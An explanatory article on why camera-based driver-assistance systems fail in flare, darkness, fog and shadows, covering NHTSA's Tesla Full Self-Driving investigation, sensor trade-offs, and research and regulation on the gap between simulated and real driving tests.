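The researchers put red and blue lights on a white Honda Civic and filmed it for 30 seconds with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, switching the lights on halfway through. They then ran four widely used object detectors on every frame. The detectors recognised the car with a confidence above 0.9 while the lights were off. Once the lights came on, the scores fluctuated and fell below 0.4 in three of the detectors. In one pair of frames, one detector's confidence was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

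The fluctuation also appeared in footage from six other driver-assistance cameras and a phone. In another test, the detectors' scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, and a light sensor pointed at the lamps measured the same rhythm. The camera in that test recorded 24 frames per second, so each cycle lasted about 18 frames, and a dip can last too long for software that ignores single-frame errors to filter out. Feldman and colleagues tried three programs that track objects from frame to frame, but none recovered the lost detections. The effect depended on the type of light. One detector scored the car above 0.9 in 90% of frames with blue lights, but below 0.4 in 20% of frames with red and blue lights.

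The researchers filmed another car from five metres away, ten times at 15-minute intervals as night fell, to separate the effect of emergency lights from that of darkness. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence stayed high even in the dark. With the lights on, one detector's lowest score fell from 0.95 in the brightest daylight to 0.59 in complete darkness. At that distance, darkness alone did little harm, and the problem was flare in a dark scene. A score of 0.59 would still clear a threshold of 0.5, so the flare in this test weakened the detection without preventing it.

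The study shows that a camera sold in a Tesla can produce images in which several good detectors fail to detect a car in plain view. It does not explain the Tesla crashes, because the researchers had no access to Tesla's own detector and used general-purpose ones. They also had trouble finding training images of emergency lights at night, so they added artificial lights to about 27,500 night-time pictures. These pictures, together with a filter that removes flare, raised the average confidence of two detectors by 0.20. Feldman and colleagues sent their findings to NHTSA, which replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights.

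### Pedestrians on a dark test track

Whole cars have performed poorly in night tests, though results are improving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, introduced a night test of automatic emergency braking for pedestrians in August 2022. Four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). The motoring organisation AAA found that the cars it tested avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025, as AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports. A track test cannot establish the journal's conclusion that the technology is significantly reducing night-time crashes, because drivers on real roads meet pedestrians at other speeds and angles, and many still drive older cars.

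To test how clothing affects crash prevention, IIHS drove three cars at 25 miles per hour toward an adult-sized dummy in black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or reflective strips like those on a roadworker's uniform. The lighting ranged from none to 20 lux, the level the US government recommends. Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention* reports that the Subaru Forester avoided a collision in all but one scenario, while the Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 often failed. In AAA's tests, the effects of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

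Too little light cannot explain these failures, because reflective strips send far more of the headlights' light back to the camera than black cloth does. The strips may overload their pixels while the body between them stays dark. Or the network may have been trained on few images of people dressed this way, and so may not recognise a pattern of bright bars as a person. Engineers could look for the first fault in a simulator with accurate optics, but however good the optics were, they would find the second only if the scenario included a reflective jacket. The Subaru's success shows that a car on sale to the public can handle most of these cases.

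Carmakers now have a commercial reason to improve, because the highest IIHS award for 2026 requires systems that are better at preventing pedestrian crashes. So far, 45 vehicles have earned it. But neither the award's requirements nor the US standard's night tests penalise needless braking.

### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's largest case about poor visibility concerns daylight hazards as much as night ones. On 17 October 2024 the agency opened PE24031, a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and the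 number of cars covered had grown from 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA limits reduced visibility to conditions that the car cannot clear for itself. This excludes from the case ordinary darkness, which headlights can clear, and general rain, which wipers can clear. Fog and dust are harder to deal with because they scatter light between the camera and the object, so stronger headlights brighten the haze as well as the object.

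The investigation centres on software that Tesla calls a degradation detection system, which the company introduced when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. The system is meant to recognise when the cameras can no longer see well enough and to warn the driver in time to take over. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it either did not recognise common conditions that were impairing the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, and in each one Full Self-Driving lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

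A late alert is of little use because a driver at 65 miles per hour who takes two seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 118 metres to stop. In 2024 Tesla also made its "FSD Degraded" warning less noticeable by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime, and NHTSA has asked why. Tesla may have wanted to make the detector's false alarms less annoying, but the change also makes real warnings easier to miss.

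The drivers may not have known they needed to step in. NHTSA's request quotes a reply by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, to someone who had mentioned the system's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight: "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another post, Tesla promised that the system could drive in whiteout conditions. The agency has asked Tesla whether such statements are accurate.

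Tesla began work on an improved degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned that the updated version also fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers properly, and it is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

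In April 2025 Tesla announced a second remedy, "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The name suggests that the network receives the pixels' raw counts, without the processing that turns them into a picture. That could preserve faint detail that smoothing would remove, but it could not recover anything from pixels that have overflowed or remove the randomness that flare adds.

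Nine crashes are known among the 3.2 million cars, but the true number is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla also receives no data from a crash that destroys a car's communications equipment. The most violent crashes are therefore among the most likely to be missing from Tesla's automatic records.

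NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer its 24 questions, then extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). By early December, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the closure of its investigation.

NHTSA wants to know how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used to train, validate and test its degradation detectors, and how often the detectors were right and wrong. The answers could reveal a good deal about why Tesla's checks did not prevent these failures. Tesla foresaw that its cameras could be blinded, since it built software to detect it. If the test data contained few such examples, the tests barely covered these conditions. If it contained many and the detectors did well on them, the test examples probably differed from the road in some way that mattered.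 If the detectors did badly, Tesla released them despite the poor results.

### What other sensors add

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. Because it supplies its own light, it works at least as well in the dark as by day, when sunlight adds stray photons. Fog, exhaust and spray can cause false returns by reflecting a pulse before it reaches anything solid. A highly reflective road sign can produce a halo of false points around it, and a wet road or a window can act as a mirror, making an object appear where there is none. Lidar can also miss very dark surfaces at long range, because they reflect so little of the pulse.

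Radar locates objects by the echoes of radio waves a few millimetres long, which pass through fog and dust with little loss. The change in the echo's frequency gives the closing speed. But a car's radar measures direction less precisely than a camera. At 130 metres, an error of one degree is more than two metres, enough to make a vehicle in the next lane, or a sign beside the road, appear to be in the car's path. Echoes that bounce off guard rails or tunnel walls can make the radar detect vehicles that aren't there. Some systems discard echoes from stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges and steel plates, so they may miss a stopped truck.

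Thermal cameras detect the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. They need no light, and headlights don't dazzle them, so a pedestrian on a cold night stands out. But on a hot evening, when the road is about as warm as the pedestrian's clothes, the contrast can vanish. Warm manhole covers, steam vents and exhaust plumes can look like something alive. Ordinary glass blocks this radiation, so a thermal camera cannot sit behind the windscreen with the car's other cameras.

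### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

After dropping radar, Tesla also removed its cars' ultrasonic sensors in 2022. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-written summary on the Chinese site Sina Finance, gives Musk's reasoning that conflicting sensor readings create ambiguity, which is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. Tesla developed its own high-precision radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, but then dropped it on the grounds that it lowered the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio. Tesla also expects a network trained on driving data from millions of cars to make up for the simpler hardware.

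Most large Chinese carmakers treat lidar as a safety backup for conditions in which cameras do badly. A specialist at a lidar maker argues that the rarity of unusual road conditions across the industry doesn't help a driver who meets one. Cost used to be a strong objection to lidar, but 试驾备忘录 reports that a unit costs thousands of yuan and that cars priced around 100,000 yuan now carry one.

A simple example illustrates Musk's point about disagreement. Suppose a camera at night misses 9% of real obstacles and falsely reports one in 9% of empty scenes, as in the earlier example. A radar misses 10% of obstacles and gives false alarms in 5% of empty scenes, and the two sensors' errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, misses fall to 0.9% but false alarms rise to 14%. If it brakes only when both do, false alarms fall to 0.5% but misses rise to 18%.

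Engineers can do better by weighing the two reports. A camera report alone multiplies the odds of a real obstacle by 10 (0.91/0.09). If the radar agrees, the factor is 182. If the radar detects nothing, the factor is 1.06, so the two results almost cancel out. This is the ambiguity that Musk objects to. But a car without radar would face the same uncertainty without detecting it, and would treat the camera's report as fairly strong evidence. In these figures, the sensors agree more than four times in five.

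The argument for using several sensors depends on engineers knowing how reliable each one is. If they trust a radar that often reports bridges as trucks, the combined system can be worse than the camera alone. This could have happened with Tesla's older radar, but Tesla has not published the measurements that would show whether it did.

The crash evidence does not settle the question either. All the cars in EA26002 were using camera-only software, and radar would probably have detected some of the vehicles they hit in fog or dust. But NHTSA has not compared them with similar cars that kept radar. Tesla has given the agency an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive, but the contents are not public, and Tesla has obtained more time to answer questions about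 the document, among others. In Tesla's favour, the company released version 15 of Full Self-Driving in November 2026 with changes to how it controls speed in bad weather. Musk also endorsed an owner's favourable account of driving in fog, but one owner's drive is very weak evidence because most drivers never experience this failure.

### Is phantom braking mainly a night problem?

The evidence points away from camera noise as the cause of phantom braking. In the largest official record, the Tesla case PE22002, many drivers described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. Hard-edged shadows need strong light, which gives the camera plenty of photons, so the error is probably in interpreting a sharp image. Reducing noise would not help, and a sharper shadow might even look more solid.

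These complaints do not show the risk per mile, however. People drive more by day than at night, so more complaints would come from daytime even if the risk were the same. NHTSA's closing summary does not give the share of miles or the share of complaints that were in daylight. Drivers may also report night-time braking less often, because in the dark they are less sure the road was empty and may assume the car detected something they could not see.

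A proper comparison would need false braking events per mile at each light level, from the same cars running the same software. NHTSA has asked Tesla for something close to this. Question 16 of its July request covers every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, with counts of correct and false detections and any resulting increase in missed hazards. Tesla's answer was due on 23 September. But the agency's definition of reduced visibility leaves out ordinary darkness, so even a complete answer might cover glare and fog without giving a rate for a clear, dark road.

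## The difference between a simulated test and a real one

If a bridge's shadow makes a car brake on a real road, an accurate simulation of that road would make the same software brake in the same place. The sim-to-real gap may be in the camera images, in how the car moves, or in whether the car passes the test. A gap in one doesn't always mean a gap in the others. For example, a simulator can give the right test result with crude images or the wrong one with convincing images.

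### Six parts of a test

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) divide a test into six components. The examples of differences in this table are illustrative.

| Component | What it covers | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The road, the weather and the light | The simulated bridge casts a softer shadow than the real one |
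| Other road users | Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and how they behave | Simulated drivers never tailgate |
| Perception | The sensors and the data they produce | The simulated camera has no lens flare |
| Localization | The car's estimate of its own position and motion | The simulator supplies the exact position, while the real car loses its satellite signal under the bridge |
| Actuation | Steering, brakes, motor and the car's physical response | The simulated brakes respond without delay |
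| Computing hardware | The computer in the car and the software running on it | A data-centre computer finishes each calculation sooner |

Each component can be real or simulated independently of the others. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, for example, the brakes are real but the camera images are simulated. In a mixed-reality test, a real vehicle uses its real sensors, and engineers add virtual objects to the sensors' output. Tests with the same name can still differ in some details, such as whether the other cars are real. A test reliably reveals a fault only if the components that cause the fault are real or accurately simulated.

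### What the term does and does not mean

People use "sim-to-real gap" for two problems. One arises in training. A network that learns to drive in a simulator may learn things that are true only there, such as that every road surface is evenly grey, and then fail on real roads. The other arises in testing, when a car passes a simulated test it would fail on the road, or the reverse. The testing problem can affect a system trained only on real driving. It may fail in the simulator because the simulated images differ from those it was trained on, even though it drives well on real roads.

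Phantom braking in a car already on sale raises the question of why the maker's tests did not prevent it. More realistic training data would not necessarily make those tests more accurate.

Three other problems can look like a sim-to-real gap. Domain shift is a difference between two sets of data, usually the training data and the data the system receives later. A network trained in California may do badly in Norwegian snow, though no simulator is involved. Poor robustness means that a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. If a slightly darker shadow makes the car brake both in the simulator and on the road, the software is fragile but the simulated test is accurate. Finally, some simulators give different results when engineers repeat the same test, for instance because two programs finish in a different order.

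Engineers can reduce the effect of this randomness by running the test many times, but repetition does not remove the difference between simulated and real results. If a car brakes falsely in 2% of simulated runs and 10% of real ones, a million simulated runs will still give an estimate very close to 2%.

### False confidence and false alarms

A simulator that is easier than the road creates false confidence, because the car passes tests that it would fail in reality. Faults in the simulator also create false alarms, which are failures that would not happen on the road.

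When failures are rare, the overall agreement rate between a simulator and a track is a poor measure of how well the simulator predicts failures, so engineers need to count missed failures and false alarms separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers run the same 1,000 scenarios in a simulator and on a track, and the car fails 50 of them on the track. In the simulator it fails 30 of those 50, plus 38 that it passes on the track. The two tests agree in 942 scenarios, or about 94%, but a simulator in which the car always passed would agree in 950. The simulator missed 40% of the real failures, and more than half of the failures it produced (38 of 68) were false alarms.

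False confidence is usually more dangerous than a false alarm because it leaves customers to discover the fault. But false alarms waste time and can also make the car less safe. If unrealistic reflections make a simulated car brake, engineers may raise its braking threshold to pass the test, and the real car will then miss more hazards. A company can reduce false confidence by requiring a wider safety margin in simulation, but this produces more false alarms.

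### A small car in four kinds of test

Researchers can measure these errors only by running the same software through matching simulated and real tests. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did this in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a small model car that carried a camera and a depth sensor with a five-metre range. They built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its surroundings, using photographs of the real floor and measurements of the lane markings.

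The car drove around an indoor track, about four metres by four, with seven curves. The researchers ran four types of test:

- **Software-in-the-loop:** the car, track, sensors and obstacles were all simulated.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop:** the real car moved around the real track while motion-capture cameras recorded its position about 100 times a second. The simulator drew the view from that position, and the driving software received only the drawn view.
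- **Mixed-reality:** the software received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. In the camera image, the obstacle covered part of the real picture. In the depth data, the researchers kept the nearer of the real and virtual distances at each pixel.
- **Real:** the car used its own sensors to avoid physical obstacles.

The researchers tested two designs of driving software. The first was an end-to-end network that used only the camera. They trained it on 50 laps recorded on the real track, with no simulated images. The second was a modular system with separate perception, planning and control. It grouped nearby points in the depth data into obstacles and planned a path around them.

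The tests used three scenarios, all with stationary obstacles. The easy one had two obstacles on straight sections, where the car had plenty of time to react. The harder one had an obstacle on a turn and another immediately after it. The third used a different track in a larger room, with a different floor, narrower lane markings and a background the network had never encountered. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

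| Software and scenario | Real failures | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed-reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, obstacle on a turn | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacle on a turn | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
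| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

Simulated tests of the end-to-end network produced both kinds of error. With an obstacle on a turn, the network drove off the simulated track every time but completed every real run, so the simulated failures were false alarms. In the new room, it passed every simulated run but failed every real one, so the simulated passes gave false confidence. The researchers think the simulated images of the new room left out the visual changes that confused the network. Because both errors occurred with the same network, an engineer could not have corrected for them by assuming the simulator was always too hard or always too easy.

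The modular system's failures on the turn also disappeared in simulation. To find out why, the researchers bypassed its perception and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The car then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. This suggests that the planner was sound and that perception caused the real failures, probably because the depth sensor picked up the obstacles too late. The simulated sensor gave cleaner data and so hid the problem.

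The researchers also compared the car's paths using the Fréchet distance, the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other, with neither turning back. For the end-to-end network on the harder course, the simulated and real paths were 3.25 metres apart, on a track only four metres across. Mixed reality cut this to 0.30 metres. Part of the difference probably comes from the crashes, because the simulated car covered only 44% of the course on average, and the Fréchet distance can't be smaller than the gap between the points where the two runs ended.

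Only the mixed-reality results matched the real failure counts in all six rows, but the samples are small. The end-to-end result on the turn is strong. If the car had been equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, all five failures would have happened in simulation by chance only once in 252 times. The modular result is weaker. Under the same assumption, four failures in eight real runs and none in eight simulated ones would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Four failures in eight runs are also consistent with a true failure rate from about 16% to 84%, so the exact match between mixed reality and the real track is partly luck. The modular system's failures included collisions at the same place in both tests, which is better evidence than the matching totals.

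The match in the new room is less impressive than it looks. The network probably failed there because the background was unfamiliar, and a mixed-reality test uses the real background. The researchers had to take the car to that room to discover the failure. A mixed-reality test of a bridge shadow would likewise need a real car under a real bridge in sunlight.

### Which differences changed the result

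The same researchers measured actuation and perception separately. They sent identical commands to the real and simulated cars. On left turns, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 metres, and the simulated car's was 0.81 metres smaller, an error of 45%. On right turns, the difference was only 0.16 metres, perhaps because the designers of the digital twin had calibrated its steering on right turns. The real car needed 18 centimetres to stop, about 2 centimetres more than the simulated car.

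In straight runs lasting three seconds, the real car travelled 2.87 metres and the simulated car travelled 0.87 metres farther. The paper also gives the simulated car's average speed as 0.43 metres per second lower, which is hard to reconcile with the longer distance.

Most of these differences almost vanished in the vehicle-in-the-loop test. This was expected, since the test uses the real car, and it mainly confirms that the set-up worked. The exception was braking, where the error was about 5 centimetres, larger than in pure simulation. Although actuation was now mostly accurate, the end-to-end network was still receiving simulated images, and it failed all five runs on the turn, as it had in pure simulation.

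The simulated pictures of obstacles were very different from real ones, scoring 0.21 on a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical. Mixed-reality pictures scored 0.93, but most of a mixed-reality picture is real, so that score is a poor measure of how well the virtual obstacle matches the real one. To measure that match, the researchers divided the area shared by the outlines of the virtual and real obstacles by the total area the two outlines covered. A single obstacle 120 centimetres away scored 0.90, but two obstacles at 160 centimetres, nearer the edges of the picture, scored only 0.29. Mixed reality can therefore put an object noticeably in the wrong place, which would matter in a test that depends on whether a truck is in the car's lane or the next one.

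The size of a difference between simulation and reality is a poor guide to its effect on the test result. The steering error was large, but when the planner had the obstacles' positions, the simulated car still completed the course, and its path differed from the real one by only 0.25 metres. The control software kept comparing the car's position with the planned path and correcting it, so errors did not build up. The perception error did change the result, because the planner cannot correct for an obstacle that the perception system has not detected.

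### From a model car to a full-size one

The experiment shows that a network trained only on real images can fail in simulation and succeed in reality, or the reverse, and that simulated sensors can conceal a perception fault. A carmaker cannot use these results to estimate how often its own simulator is wrong. Lambertenghi and colleagues used an open-source simulator whose images are not fully realistic, and they acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the gap between simulation and reality. They expect similar problems with industrial simulators and full-size cars, though not to the same degree. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

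The physical results are especially hard to scale up. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), an earlier comparison, reports that cars of this type are a sixteenth of full size. The sideways acceleration in a turn is *v*²/*r*, where *v* is the speed and *r* is the radius of the turn. If every length shrinks by a factor of 16, the speed has to shrink by a factor of 4 to keep the acceleration the same. The model car averaged about 0.6 metres per second, so turning put about the same demand on its tyres as it would on those of a full-size car at 5 miles per hour. The results therefore don't show how a full-size car would brake or steer at highway speed.

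The experiment also left out several of the six components. The obstacles never moved, so it did not test how other road users behave. The modular system took its position from the tracking equipment, which was accurate to less than a millimetre. The driving software ran on the same desktop workstation in every test, so the tests could not reveal differences caused by a car's own computer. Neither room had low sun, headlights or rain. Full-size cars face all of these, so the experiment may understate the number of ways a simulated test can go wrong, even if it overstates the effect of poor images.

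Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella had already found, using a similar car, that simulation can both underestimate and overestimate failures. They compared three lane-keeping networks on a real track and in a digital twin. The networks chose almost the same steering angles in both, but the cars' paths differed because small steering errors change what the camera sees next. The real car failed more often and more severely than the simulated one when the researchers degraded the images, but the simulated car failed more often when they added patterns designed to fool the networks. The 2025 experiment also showed which component was responsible in particular cases.

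### What researchers measure

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) searched 4,195 publications and found 235 peer-reviewed studies since 2018 that measure the sim-to-real gap in driving tests or try to reduce it. Their study is a systematic mapping, which classifies research without combining the results into one estimate. Of the 235 studies, 109 address realistic scenarios and road users, 105 address perception, 62 address the test car's own behaviour and movement, and only seven address localization. Some studies address more than one of these topics.

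More than three-quarters of the studies try to reduce the gap. But a more realistic simulated image helps testing only if it makes the test's result more reliable. To show this, researchers have to measure how much the simulated input differs from the real one, then check whether the difference changes what the driving software does and whether that change turns a pass into a failure or the reverse.

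Better-looking images in a simulator may have no effect on the car's braking, but a very small timing error can change the test result when the car barely has room to stop. At 30 metres per second, a simulated computer that responds a tenth of a second too early gives the car an extra 3 metres to stop. If the real car would need 1 more metre to avoid hitting an obstacle, the simulated car stops 2 metres short of it and passes the test.

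Few studies measure enough to follow all three steps. The researchers sorted the measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 of the 235 studies use more than one family, nine use at least three, and three use all four. Sensor comparisons appear in 107 studies and safety outcomes in 34. Just eight report a pass rate or how often the system had to hand over control. Eighty-nine studies tested no driving function, so they could not measure the simulator's effect on one.

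A study that uses several families may not connect them, and the mapping does not show how many do. It also leaves out industrial reports. Carmakers may have made these comparisons privately, but outsiders cannot check them. Of the 235 published studies, 188 have no public code, data or other test material.

### What practitioners say about fidelity

The nine industry practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed reported the same weakness. A system analyst in Sweden and the senior engineer at the British technology company said that lighting and shadows are costly or difficult to reproduce faithfully. Many of the Tesla complaints involved shadows on sunny roads, so these accounts support the idea that an ordinary simulated test could miss such a fault, but neither interviewee was describing Tesla's simulator.

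Some companies hope to narrow the gap with scenes reconstructed from real recordings, though materials, reflections and objects that change shape remain difficult to reproduce. The chief engineer at a Chinese carmaker also found it hard to judge how realistic a simulated image or lidar scan is. The interviewees had no established way to decide when a simulation is realistic enough. In a planning test, engineers can compare positions and speeds directly, but an image has millions of pixels, and a difference too small for a person to notice may still affect a neural network.

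A network's behaviour can also change when engineers compress it for the car's computer. The interviewees' remedy is to adjust the compressed network and rerun the simulated tests. But tests run on a data-centre computer will not show whether the car's computer is too slow.

One interviewee, who manages a small company in Japan, pointed out that developers rarely publish comparable results or details of their sensors and test procedures. The interviews suggest that the academic literature lacks comparisons because of a difficulty that companies also face.

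### What UN and EU rules require

European regulators accept simulation as evidence if the manufacturer shows that it is credible. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how to show this for fully automated vehicles. The requirements described here come from the original text, which the European Commission amended in March 2026.

The manufacturer must describe its simulation tools, the purpose of each test, its modelling assumptions and how accurate the models need to be. It must document the real data it used to check the models and show that the data covers the functions it wants to simulate. It must justify how much disagreement it allows between simulation and reality, list the scenarios in which it compared the two, and record which version of the tools produced each result. The people who check and use the simulator must have suitable training. The approval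 authority examines this documentation, and the assessment defines the limits within which the manufacturer may rely on the simulator.

The new UN rules follow a similar approach. The UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), and the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale is UN Regulation 185. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) formally notified those countries of it, and they can still decline to apply it. UN News reports that manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's full life cycle. Draft guidance on the rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, explains how to assess a simulator's credibility but adds no obligations.

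A separate UN regulation on driver-assistance systems has an annex on the credibility of virtual tests. None of these rules governed the Teslas in the US investigation, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

### Would these checks reveal a perception gap?

In the simplest case, a simulator bypasses perception and gives the planner a perfect list of objects. The rules require the manufacturer to state what its simulator covers, so an attentive assessor should notice this and not accept the test as evidence about cameras. Such tests do have a legitimate use. According to the mapping study, Euro NCAP, the European organisation that rates new cars for safety, permits idealised perception in its virtual tests and combines them with physical checks. But these tests leave out perception errors, and in the model-car experiment the modular system passed every run with perfect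 information about the obstacles but failed half of the real runs with its own sensor.

If the simulator does produce camera images, the manufacturer could show that they have similar brightness, contrast and edges to real ones, and an assessor might accept that. The braking software could still respond differently to the real and simulated images. A stronger check is to run the same software on matching real and simulated drives and compare its decisions, including cases where it only just passes or fails.

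The choice of scenarios matters just as much. In the easy scenario of the model-car experiment, all four types of test gave the same result for both designs. A manufacturer that compared simulation with reality only in that scenario could have shown the authority perfect agreement between the two. But the same simulator gave wrong results when an obstacle stood on a turn and when the car entered a new room. The EU regulation addresses this by requiring enough scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs in the same way outside them. This is very hard to demonstrate for perception, because nobody has a complete list of the visual details that might affect a network.

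An assessor also depends heavily on what the manufacturer provides. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reviews five approaches to assessing credibility and finds that they rely largely on self-reported information, with few ways to verify it independently. This weakness matters most when a supplier has built part of the simulator. The paper also identifies a second problem, which is that these approaches assess single models, while a driving simulator combines many. A camera model and a lighting model may each pass their own checks and still produce an unrealistic shadow together. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer must explain why it trusts material from outside its own team, but this explanation does not test the material independently.

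The EU regulation names false and missed detections as safety hazards, and lists shadows and sunlight among the conditions that can disturb a system. In its test for needless braking, the vehicle must not demand emergency braking harder than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The braking in the bridge example, at 3.5 metres per second squared, is within that limit. The test would also miss harder braking for a shadow unless the authority chose a stretch of road that had one.

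## Whether simulation can reproduce a phantom-braking event

Simulation could avoid the EU test's dependence on a suitable road, because engineers can add a bridge and a low sun to any virtual road. But the software will brake there only if the simulator reproduces whatever made it brake on the real road.

### One bridge in six kinds of test

Suppose the car from the earlier example approaches the bridge towards dusk at 30 metres per second, with the sun low ahead. The bridge casts a dark band across the damp road, and beside it the wet surface reflects the bright sky and part of a bridge pillar. From 130 metres away, these dark and bright patches resemble the back of a stopped car, and the camera-based detector scores them at 0.55, just above its threshold of 0.5. The car brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared for two seconds, until it is close enough that the patches no longer resemble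 a car. The figures are invented.

At that distance, a real car is about 21 pixels wide and 17 high in the image from a camera with 26 pixels per degree. The false car therefore covers about 350 pixels, and a simulated test will reveal the fault only if the simulator gets those pixels nearly right.

| Test | Does it contain the false car? | What happens if the software brakes? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator that passes object lists to the planner | No, because the list is correct | The simulated car slows, but it has no reason to brake |
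| Rendered virtual world | Only if the light, road surface, lens, noise and image processing are close enough | The images follow the car |
| Log replay | Yes, if a car recorded it | The images continue as recorded |
| Scene rebuilt from a log | Probably, if a car recorded it and the rebuilt scene keeps the reflection | The images follow the car |
| Learned world model | Only if the model happens to generate the pattern | The images follow the car |
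| Mixed reality | Yes, if the real car is at the bridge in that light | The real car slows |

A simulation can have an accurate bridge and a convincing shadow and still miss a phantom-braking event. If the virtual road is slightly too dull, the patch might score 0.45, too low to trigger braking. The car then drives through, and the engineers have no reason to suspect a fault.

Log replay is the most faithful software-only test for a detector, because the light, lens and noise were all real. But the recording shows only what the camera saw on the original drive, even if new software would have driven differently. If a customer's car recorded its own phantom braking and the new software would not have braked, after two seconds the images show the road from 7 metres behind where the new software would have taken the car. This hardly matters if the engineers only want to know whether the software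 still detects a car that isn't there.

The storage format can also limit log replay. If a company keeps only compressed video, it cannot use the recording to test software that reads the camera's raw pixel values.

A compromise is to add a few synthetic views to the log, showing the scene from positions the car might have reached. Engineers then test the software from each position, giving more weight to positions near the end of its planned path. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that, across 83 planners, this method explained 80% of the variation in full-simulation results while the planner did a sixth of the computation. Because the comparison was with another simulator, it does not show how well either one predicts driving on a road.

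Mixed reality requires the real place and light, and Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, has a partial solution. *The ultimate driving test for AI* (Urtasun, 2025) describes how the company drives a real truck on a test track while the truck's computer adds virtual traffic to the camera and lidar data within a few milliseconds. The computer can also change the lighting, so the company doesn't have to wait for dusk. Because this dusk is simulated, however, it raises the same doubts as a rendered one.

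*Sim-on-Wheels* (2023), an earlier mixed-reality project, found only a small difference between a car's braking for real and virtual obstacles. The researchers also noticed slight differences in sunlight and the shape of shadows. These didn't matter when the car had a solid obstacle to stop for, but they could determine whether it braked at the bridge.

### Rebuilding a scene from a recorded drive

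Engineers can overcome the main limit of log replay by turning the recording into a three-dimensional scene. Waabi reconstructs the shape, appearance and materials of real objects from camera images and lidar. A widely used method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a huge number of soft-edged, partly transparent blobs. Each blob has a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour, and the colour can vary with the viewing direction.

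To draw a pixel, the software blends the blobs along the line of sight, from nearest to farthest:

C = *c*₁α₁ + *c*₂α₂(1 − α₁) + *c*₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

Here *c* is a blob's colour and α is its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest two blobs each have an opacity of 0.6, the first contributes 60% of its colour and the second 24% (60% of the remaining 40%). The software compares the resulting images with the recorded ones and adjusts the blobs until the two match closely. Each vehicle has its own set of blobs, so engineers can move or remove it. The software can then draw the scene from a position the recording car never occupied.

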